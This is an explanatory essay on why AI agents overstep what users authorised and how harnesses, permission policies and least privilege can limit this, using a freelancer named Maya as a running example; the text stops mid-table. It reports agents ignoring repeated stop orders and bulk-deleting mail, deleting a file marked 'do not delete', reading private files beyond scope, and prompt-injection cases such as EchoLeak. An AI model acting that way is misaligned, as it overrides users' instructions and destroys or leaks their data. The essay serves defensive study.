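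The overstep rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The harness, meaning the software around the model, made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, and in 27.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the low figure to OpenHands' tendency to ask before continuing, but this explanation is uncertain because they had turned off its confirmation mode. The harnesses differed much less in AuthorizationBench, where OpenHands had a rate of 18.1% and the other two had rates of 19.6% and 19.7%, but the tasks, the models and the version of OpenHands were also different. A harness's low overstep rate on one kind of work may not hold for another.

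*SNARE* (2026), a related test of coding agents, found oversteps in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. SNARE deliberately steers its runs towards the scenarios that cause the most trouble, so little can be concluded from the fact that this rate is very close to AuthorizationBench's.

### Whether a clearer instruction helps

When no attacker is involved, the most obvious cause of overstepping is an instruction with vague scope. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses tasks that are easy to complete but hard to complete safely, because the instruction doesn't specify what the agent may touch or how far it may go. The agent has to guess, and the paper attributes the resulting overreach to the missing information rather than malice.

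A user could respond by writing the limits down. Qu and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user consented to. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the older model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The gap was about the same for a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, and smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overstepped in 15.8% of runs without the statement and 3.9% with it.

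The effect was smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files in the folder and the number of distractions. With the same product and model, the rate was 11.8% when the prompt marked things as out of scope and 14.4% when it didn't. Chance could easily explain the 2.6-point gap. Qu and colleagues treat the pilot figure as an upper limit for scenarios especially sensitive to wording.

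In one run, the prompt stated what was out of scope, and a file in the folder was marked "do not delete". The agent still classed the whole folder as temporary leftovers and deleted that file, along with an old database script that the user needed for compliance.

"Archive newsletters, and don't delete anything" is still a better instruction than "keep my inbox under control". It takes Maya a few seconds to write and leaves the agent with one less thing to guess. But the evidence doesn't support relying on it where a mistake would do serious harm, and it can't cover everything the agent might find and misuse. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find one quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched the user's home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file there, although the request was clear enough and didn't call for such a search.

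### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case involving a real mailbox is Summer Yue's. She is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her mail to OpenClaw, a personal agent running on her Mac mini. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

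The same routine had worked for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox, and she later admitted that this had made her overconfident. On the real inbox, the agent started trashing messages in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 PM what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there. In its apology, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

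The screenshot shows the commands and the messages that failed to stop them. Yue inferred the cause. She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. In compaction, the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her.

One exchange seems to contradict it. Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, and it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model could have replied this way without any trace of the original, which makes the reply weak evidence either way. The agent also said it had saved a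 "hard rule" in its memory file to get explicit approval in future. That rule is another instruction in words, and it depends on the model to follow it, as the first one did.

Another possible cause is a standing instruction to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested this, Yue said she had beforehand removed all such instructions she could find from the agent's files, but added, "Maybe I missed something". The two explanations could both be true. If compaction removed the request to wait but an instruction to be proactive remained, the agent was left with an instruction to act and none to wait. None of the tests described here isolates the effect of such instructions. AuthorizationBench comes closest with its conflicting authorisations, where a standing setting and a current instruction call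 for different behaviour. A user who wants an agent to suggest and wait should at least look for older instructions that tell it to act.

### How compaction loses an instruction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and searching a large mailbox fills it quickly. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness has a model summarise the older part and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session. OpenClaw's guide, *Sessions and memory*, suggests turning on a "memory flush" so that notes survive the summarising.

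In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation to see whether her explanation was plausible. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete mail, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the harness compacted it. The researchers then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

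In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. The agent deleted nothing in the other 47 sessions where the instruction was lost, and it deleted mail in two where the summary had kept the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be why a reminder wasn't enough. The experiment used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It makes Yue's account plausible but doesn't establish what happened on her Mac mini.

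Summaries keep the goal of a task and its current state because the agent needs both to carry on. They easily leave out instructions about how to do the task, which contribute nothing to the next step. Wang and colleagues placed single instructions of this sort in long conversations and found that only 17% survived on average. They had stitched many of these conversations together from unrelated ones, which could make a lone instruction seem irrelevant. But even in unstitched records of coding agents at work, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build.

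In one of Wang and colleagues' sets of conversations, about 90% of the instructions survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, but fewer survived as it grew towards 100,000. A trial on a small mailbox can therefore go well for weeks without testing whether instructions survive in longer text. A user would learn more by giving the agent read-only access to a copy of her real mailbox.

Compaction weakens the user's own rules most. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, let the conversation grow, and then made a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while it was still in view. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. The compaction settings were deliberately severe, and the final request was explicitly for the forbidden action, so a model that had lost the rule had every reason to comply. For arbitrary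 rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on email to outsiders, the rate rose by 50 percentage points. For general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, it rose by only six percentage points, because models tend to refuse these requests without being told. Maya's wish to see client messages first is an arbitrary rule in this sense, since no model would infer it from its training.

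Where the rule was placed also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, the rate didn't rise when Chen put the rule in the system message, a block of standing text that the harness supplied to the model and didn't compact. The rate rose 50 points when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user, and 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. A product may put the instructions from its settings page in any of these places, so Maya would have to ask the provider which one holds hers and whether the harness restores them after each summary.

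Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy, in which a separate program extracts the user's constraints from the conversation and adds them to the summary unchanged. More than 90% of the constraints then survived, and the model chose the permitted option in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. The test used multiple-choice questions rather than actions in a mailbox, and even on these the model sometimes picked the other answer when the instruction was in its context.

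## Written rules enforced outside the model

An instruction given in words works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. A policy has neither limitation, because the harness stores the rules outside the conversation, where compaction can't drop them, and checks every tool call against them before carrying it out. The hard part is writing rules that match what the user meant.

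### How a rule stops a call

Suppose Maya doesn't want the agent to delete any mail. She, the provider or a model turns that wish into a rule about a tool, such as "forbid mail.delete". Later, while sorting newsletters, the model proposes a call to mail.delete. The harness checks the tool and its arguments (the details the model has filled in, such as a message number, a recipient or a price) against the rules. It refuses this call, but under other rules it might run the call or ask Maya to approve it. The check is deterministic, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result, regardless of any justification in the model's output.

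*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a rule language for such checks. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as requiring an amount to be below a limit or a recipient to be on a list. The harness applies the forbidding rules first, so no other rule can override them, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it responds to a blocked call with an error message that gives the reason, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task. It can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

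Blocking unlisted calls is important because an agent that is denied one action looks for another way to get the same result. An agent that is not allowed to delete a message might move it to the trash, or create a filter that deletes the next one. A policy that listed only forbidden tools would have to anticipate each of these workarounds.

The model must also be unable to change or bypass the check. OpenClaw-style personal agents keep their standing instructions in text files. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that these files only steer the model, so later text can override them. In all four agents they examined, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. An agent that can edit its own policy file, or take the access token and call Gmail directly, can ignore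 the policy.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) compare six places to check whether an agent's action is allowed, from a guard next to the model to the service itself. A guard near the model has the most information about the task but is the easiest to bypass. A service such as Gmail is hard to bypass, but it can often identify only whose credential it received, not why the agent is calling. They recommend checks in several places.

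Many products enforce only coarse rules. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks include controls over which tools an agent may use but, by default, don't check whether each use of a tool is authorised. With only these controls, Maya can block the agent from using the shop but can't set a price limit.

### Least privilege

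Under least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a program should have only the access its job requires. Few organisations manage to follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Models don't reliably make up for this by choosing the weaker tool. In a test with 544 scenarios that the paper also cites, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

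Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at five levels. The examples here are Maya's.

| Level | What the limit covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the model can see | The agent has no tool for changing Gmail's settings |
| Call | Whether this step needs this tool | While it summarises mail, the agent can't place orders |
| Argument | The recipient, object or amount | The agent can order toner, but only up to $80 |
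| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | The harness withholds messages from Maya's bank |
| Sub-agent | What a helper agent receives | A helper that compares toner prices gets no access to mail |

Account permissions mostly work at the first of these levels. The fourth level deserves more attention than it usually gets, because blocking outgoing mail can't keep a passport scan from a model that has already read it.

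### Maya's policy

Maya's three sentences could become the policy below. The harness reads it from the top and applies the first line that fits. She still wants to see everything first, with one exception. The agent may send short acknowledgements to two project managers she has worked with for years, whose addresses are on a list called REGULARS.

```
forbid  mail.delete
forbid  mail.create_filter
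allow   mail.search, mail.read
allow   mail.archive         if the sender is on NEWSLETTERS
allow   mail.save_draft
allow   mail.send            if the only recipient is on REGULARS
                             and it replies to that person's message
                             and it has no attachment
                             and it is under 200 characters
ask     mail.send
allow   calendar.add_event   if the calendar is "Deadlines"
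                             and there are no guests
allow   shop.order           if the product is "black toner"
                             and the quantity is 1
                             and the total is at most $80
refuse  everything else
```

This policy separates drafting from sending, which no Gmail permission does. A call to archive a message may contain only the message's ID, so the harness has to look up the sender in Gmail instead of relying on the model to identify them.

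A project manager writes that a translation is due on 14 November. The model proposes calendar.add_event with that date, the calendar "Deadlines" and an empty guest list. The call meets both conditions, so the harness rightly runs it without interrupting Maya. If the model had added the project manager as a guest, the call would have reached the last line and failed, and no invitation would have gone out.

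**A call rightly refused.** The agent decides that 200 old newsletters are clutter and proposes to delete them. The first line of the rules forbids deletion, so nobody has to settle whether "under control" includes it. The harness returns the refusal to the model, and the agent archives the newsletters instead.

**A wrongly refused call.** Toner now costs $76, and delivery adds $6. Maya would readily pay the $82, and her instruction to reorder toner reasonably covers delivery. But the rule limits the total including delivery, so the harness refuses the order and the printer runs out of toner. She could raise the limit to $100 or replace the refusal with an approval request. With either change, some orders she doesn't want could also go through.

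A call can comply with the policy and still do something the user never approved. Suppose one of the two project managers asks whether Maya can translate 40 pages by Friday, and the agent replies, "Yes, that works. You'll have everything by Friday at the usual rate." The harness sends the message because it meets every rule in the policy: the recipient is on the list, and the message is a reply, has no attachment and is well under 200 characters. Maya has now promised a week's work that she never agreed to do.

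The harness can check a message's length but not whether it commits Maya to anything. Surapani and colleagues describe the same weakness in an email tool call that passes every formal check even though the body contains customer data from a different task. Maya could allow only one fixed sentence, such as "Thank you, I have received your files." Even that could commit her if the project manager had written "reply to accept".

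Checking each call on its own leaves other gaps. The toner rule would let the agent place ten orders in one morning, as long as each was for one cartridge and totaled no more than $80. To prevent this, the harness also has to count earlier orders. The rule also works only with a connector that has a tool called shop.order. In a browser, the harness may receive only clicks and typed text, and a click on "Buy now" doesn't include the product or the total.

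### What research systems and products offer

The most systematic comparison of such arrangements is *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems that let users influence the policy. It leaves out systems with one policy for everyone, because people want different things. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would block a traveller who books through a small agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants the agent to share those details.

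The systems differ in who writes the rules. In six, the user states them in ordinary language. Five others predict the rules without asking her for any, usually from her request or from what the agent is doing, and one extrapolates from a few of her earlier decisions. The rest require more work from her, such as choosing from fixed options like "always", "once" and "never", or writing structured rules like Maya's.

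The user's words or choices must then become rules that a harness can apply. In some systems, her choice is already a rule, or a fixed program translates it into one. In others, a model translates it, which is easier for her, but the model can make mistakes she doesn't notice. For example, if the model turns "don't bother my clients" into a ban on emailing three addresses, the agent can still email a fourth client.

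Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules deterministically, three of them by asking the user to decide. Others let a model judge whether a call complies, or have a model write new enforcement code. Michael and Roesner found no system that combined little work for the user, rules with a formally defined meaning, and deterministic enforcement. Only six systems clearly let the user change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious shortcoming for agents meant to run for months.

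Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These products were better at letting users change their settings over time. Otherwise they tended towards one of two extremes, either asking the user about action after action or leaving the decision to a reviewer model she had little control over.

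Some settings also did less than their names suggested. Claude offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and its connector call was marked as not requiring approval. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without the approval that the chat mode required.

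The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe their behaviour but not their internal rules. Their tests also predate Muse, Dots and Duet. A user of any newer agent can repeat the draft test in a minute by selecting the setting that is supposed to require approval, asking for something harmless, and checking whether an approval request appears.

### What people chose when they wrote the rules

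A policy in Maya's format assumes the user is willing to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled mail, a trip to the airport and the follow-up. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were oversteps, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

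Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a reviewer model let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten, including all the oversteps, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote a policy before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private information.

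| Design | Participants | Oversteps blocked | Approval requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Reviewer model first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own policy | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The policy group blocked the fewest oversteps. After adjustment for the individual actions and their order, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the reviewer-model group. The second difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions through. Writing the rules in advance reduced the number of requests, but didn't reliably save time once set-up was included.

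This was mostly because the participants had left the decisions open. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped 31 oversteps, but also 11 required actions.

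Coarse categories explain part of this. A participant who wanted the agent to pay for the airport ride but not the lounge pass had no rule that would allow one and block the other, so "ask" was a sensible answer. But both actions in the private-information category were oversteps, so "never" would have blocked nothing else there. Even so, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Like Maya, they were deciding without knowing what would come up that day.

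The policy group also accepted a larger share of the oversteps it was asked about than the other two groups (66.8%, against 40.3% and 46.1%), and the study can't establish why. One worrying possibility is that people who have set up rules feel that the system has already filtered out the bad cases, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison also covers only actions that participants had marked "ask".

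The participants had no real money or mail at stake. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the policy group to even out the numbers. In the initial sample, where assignment was random, the gaps were slightly larger, although only 16 people remained in the policy group. The results show that a policy made up mostly of "ask" leaves most decisions to be made later, but they don't show that writing one's own rules is harmful, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. Maya's policy has only one "ask" line because it names recipients, products and amounts.

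Plain-language categories also require something to decide which tools count as "deleting". Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, it agreed with human reviewers about the main action in 90% of cases. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced the failures to 11%, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence. The participants' results don't depend on this model, since Yan assigned their actions to categories by hand.

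### Rules derived for each task

Maya's policy is the same every day, so it permits the agent to order toner even while summarising mail, a task that requires no orders. Several research systems instead derive narrower rules from each request and give the agent only the permissions that task needs.

#### Progent

In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes the first set of rules before the agent has seen any outside text. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-dos in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs more tools to do this, so the model proposes wider rules. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and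 the model might propose a rule allowing that too.

In Progent, the harness applies a change to the rules automatically if it narrows what the agent may do. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused, which is checked by a solver, a program that checks logical statements. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules can be narrowed to limit posts to that name. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen them unless someone or something approves.

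Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of the rule updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

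Much of the low attack rate in these main tests comes from the rules written at the start, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% even without later updates. Refusals of bad requests played no part, because the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user.

#### MiniScope

MiniScope works on account permissions instead of individual calls. It works out which of a service's OAuth permissions include others, then calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's tools. With it, Maya would not have to compare seventeen calendar permissions herself.

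It isn't always clear which permission is smallest, however. Both calendar.app.created and calendar.events.owned let an agent enter a deadline. The first also lets it create new calendars, and the second lets it change her dentist's appointment, so neither includes the other. MiniScope chooses by assigning weights to permissions, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope leaves open whether there is only one best answer. The choice then depends on whoever set the weights. According to Michael and Roesner, users can change MiniScope's permissions between sessions but not during one.

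#### PAuth

PAuth moves the check to the services. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins by distinguishing permission to make transfers from permission to transfer $100 to Bob. A fixed limit isn't enough to enforce the second. If Maya's bank caps the agent at $500 and she asks it to pay $100, the cap would still allow a payment of $499, which she didn't authorise.

In the paper's main example, the user writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase receives this request and has a model translate it into the one call Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure so the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent requests $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

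Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 tool calls they had altered by changing an amount, swapping a tool or skipping a condition. It allowed all the tasks and blocked all the altered calls. Twenty-six of the tasks needed five or more tool calls, which the user would otherwise have had to approve one by one.

Those results depend on conditions that Maya's accounts don't meet. Every service has to run a model that can interpret requests and has to receive the text of each request, so her toner shop would learn whatever else she had written in the same message. The method also needs a concrete task, such as "Transfer $100 to Bob", which translates into one call. It can't translate "keep my inbox under control" into any particular call.

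#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small baseline of access and letting it request more within limits set by the owner. Extra access expires and uses up a budget that refills over time. Some combinations of access are forbidden, however much of the budget remains. The model sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it has a reason to choose the weaker tool and to give access back early.

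The cost per minute is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over everything the agent holds beyond its baseline. The weight *w* increases with power, from 1 for reading to 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already holds. For a combination of three elements, *s* is 1.5 when the agent holds one and 3 when it holds two. The system refuses the third.

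The proposal's worked example is a coding agent that repairs a program. If the agent takes read and write access for 20 minutes from the start, it pays 240 units. If it reads first, asks for write access only when it knows the fix, and returns both permissions as soon as it finishes, it pays 93 units and holds write access for six minutes. These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. The proposal's central open question is whether real models would respond to such prices.

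### Comparing protection and effort

The measurements come from very different tests. Yan counted the times a well-meaning agent overstepped, and had real people make the decisions. The Progent and PAuth tests counted attacks or altered calls and involved no real users.

| Approach | Protection | Lost usefulness | User's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in four categories (Yan) | Blocked 39.6% of oversteps | "Never" rules stopped 11 of 385 required actions | Four rules, then 10.9 requests in a simulated day |
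| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Little or none | Approval for 6% of rule updates |
| PAuth | Blocked all 634 altered calls | None in 100 tasks | Careful review of every task before submitting it |
| Elastic least privilege | Simulation only | Not measured | Setting the limits, then answering combined requests |

The derived rules look much stronger, but nobody has shown that they would prevent the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues found under ordinary pressure. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as a seller's text that persuades the agent to prefer one of several valid products. The same limit applies without an attacker, because an agent that reads a private finance file while looking for a sales target is using a tool the task needs.

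A user can also combine fixed and derived rules. Progent lets a user set permanent rules that apply before the task's own, and the task's rules cannot allow anything the permanent ones forbid. Maya could keep her ban on deletion and her $80 limit permanently, and let a model narrow the agent's other permissions for each task.

### When the request is unclear or someone has tampered with it

The quality of a derived policy depends on how well the model interprets the request. If the model decides that "keep my inbox under control" includes deletion, it writes a rule that allows deletion, and the harness applies that rule every time. The model is still guessing what the user meant, but it now guesses before the work starts instead of during it. If it interprets the request too narrowly, the agent has to stop halfway and ask for more permissions.

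Sharma and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and assume a clear request that the user has checked. They suggest that the agent could restate the task for confirmation, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. A payment can be restated in one sentence, but for a standing instruction Maya would have to confirm something like "archive messages from these 31 senders, never delete, and treat new senders as important", which is almost as much work as writing the policy herself.

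A request can also depend on text that someone else controls. When the user tells the agent to carry out the to-dos in Alice's email, the rules can't be complete until the agent has read the email, and a stranger's words may then influence those rules. Progent reduces this risk by having a model decide whether the rules need an update before it sees what the tool returned. But if they do, the model that writes the new rules reads the returned text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text may loosen the restrictions at this stage. Progent's approval step is meant to catch this, but it works only if the approver can tell a necessary expansion of the agent's permissions from a planted one.

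A stricter method never lets outside text change the outer limit on an agent's authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that sets this limit for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results. Helper agents can receive authority only from within that limit. Under this method, Alice's to-do list task would fail unless the limit happened to include Slack.

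Neither method helps if the outside text is part of the request. Maya might paste a client's email into the chat and write "please do what this says". Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless, and PAuth assumes that she has reviewed it carefully, so both would derive their rules from the client's words. Her ban on deletion would still hold, because she wrote it before the email arrived.

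## Hostile instructions in messages, and risky combinations of access

Maya's agent opens her inbox every morning, so anyone who knows her address, including a stranger who found her website, can add text to the model's input without a password. Text can also get in through calendar invitations, attachments and product pages. If the text contains instructions for the agent and the agent follows them, the prompt injection has succeeded.

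### Why a model can mistake a message for an order

The harness joins the user's instructions, its own standing text and the results of tool calls into one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language but can't reliably tell from that sequence who wrote them. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

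A harness can mark an email as outside content, and providers train models to distrust orders in such content. Both measures make attacks fail more often. But the mark is only text, and a model trained to distrust marked content may still follow orders in it. Willison is also suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

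### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outwards. If an agent has all three, an attacker can get it to find something private and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack. Besides email, a request to a website, an image loaded from one or a link that the user clicks can carry data out.

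Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval, or another reliable check.

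Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changes inside the user's own accounts. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) describes a test in which a malicious email, disguised as a security request from the user's employer, led the agent to delete the user's mail without asking for confirmation. The Rule of Two covers this attack, but the trifecta doesn't, because no data left the mailbox.

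An ordinary email assistant has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, can search years of correspondence, and sends replies. Meta's fictional example, "Email-Bot", has the same problem, and Meta gives three ways to solve it. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no sensitive data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

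### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's mail and files, shows why withholding permission to send mail may not be enough. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the flaw, which security researchers at Aim Labs had described. The attacker was an outsider who couldn't use Copilot but could email an employee who did. Once Copilot processed the message, the attacker could make it retrieve and leak internal data, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

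The attack worked even though Microsoft already had several defences in place. A classifier checked for injected instructions, a filter removed or redacted some output, such as external links, and a browser setting blocked content from unapproved domains. The filter and the browser setting covered ways data can leave without anyone sending an email, so granting an agent only gmail.readonly does not necessarily stop it from sending data out. The user also has to consider what the agent's browser and chat window can load.

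According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do the same for a user who combines tools from different vendors, because no single vendor controls the combination.

### What Maya could remove for each task

Under the Rule of Two, Maya removes different properties for different tasks, because removing the same one everywhere would lose most of what she wanted the agent for.

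| Task | Property removed | Arrangement | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | C | A read-only connector, no browser, and no web images or links in the summary | The agent can't act on what it finds |
| Draft replies | C | The agent writes in its chat window, and Maya copies and sends the text | Nobody gets a reply while she is asleep |
| Acknowledge files from two regular project managers | A | A separate mailbox that receives mail only from those two people | New clients have to wait |
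| Enter deadlines | C, in part | Entries without guests, in a calendar nobody else can see | Clients get no invitations, and a false date can still get in |
| Compare toner prices | B | A browser profile with no signed-in accounts | She has to supply the details and place the order herself |
| Reorder toner | A | A connector that orders one fixed product, in a session without mail | No price comparison, and no substitute if the product is out of stock |

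The agent needs an account with a card to reorder toner, and the order changes something in the world, so the agent must not also read untrusted text. It can't avoid such text in a browser, because the shop's page includes whatever sellers and reviewers have written on it. Maya would then have to approve each order.

Trusting senders also has a weakness, because hostile text can arrive from a trusted address if an attacker takes over a project manager's mailbox or the project manager forwards a stranger's message. Maya's policy of allowing only short replies without attachments would limit the damage, but a 200-character reply could still contain a sign-in code or a bank account number.

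Meta defines the rule for a single session with a fresh context window, but personal agents save notes between sessions. A note saved from Monday's mail can put a stranger's words into Friday's shopping session, even if that session has no access to mail. Maya would therefore need separate memories as well as separate sessions. Meta acknowledges that background runs are also difficult, because asking a person for approval during them may be disruptive or ineffective.

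### Harmless permissions that combine

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss this kind of danger. For example, the password-reset route into Maya's shop account needs both a browser and access to her mail. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient because each permission may be justified while the combination gives an agent authority that nobody meant to grant.

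Parisel's theory deals with companies that run many agents. It arranges the company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches, and measures how far apart two permitted actions are:

*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

*D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If two resources share only the root of the tree, *D* is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. If they share a branch one level down, the second factor is 1/8. A high score means the actions span distant and sensitive parts of the company.

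One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Under the theory, this influence counts when the distance between their actions reaches a threshold the company has chosen. Everything the second agent may do is then part of the first agent's effective authority.

In one of Parisel's examples, the first agent writes to wire-transfer records and to a queue that authorises software releases. The second reads that queue and the release manifest. Each scores about 0.22, well within the single-agent limit of 0.5. The theory still flags the pair, because the first agent can authorise access to something the second can reach and can influence the second through the queue.

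So splitting Maya's agent in two may not help. If a mail agent writes deadlines and notes to a calendar, and a shopping agent reads that calendar, a stranger's instruction can pass from the first to the second. The split works only if she also restricts what may pass between the two agents, for example to dates alone.

The theory has no empirical test, and its worked example is invented. It ignores the order of actions, and it sets the distance between reading a file and deleting it at zero, although deletion is far more serious. Someone with three accounts will get little use from its numbers, but can still apply the underlying check by listing what each agent or session can write and seeing which others read it.

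### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published more detail on this than its competitors. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic covered four settings and often reported repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors against known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports the figures below, which come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The first test, from the security firm Gray Swan, used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and on-screen work.

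| Model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
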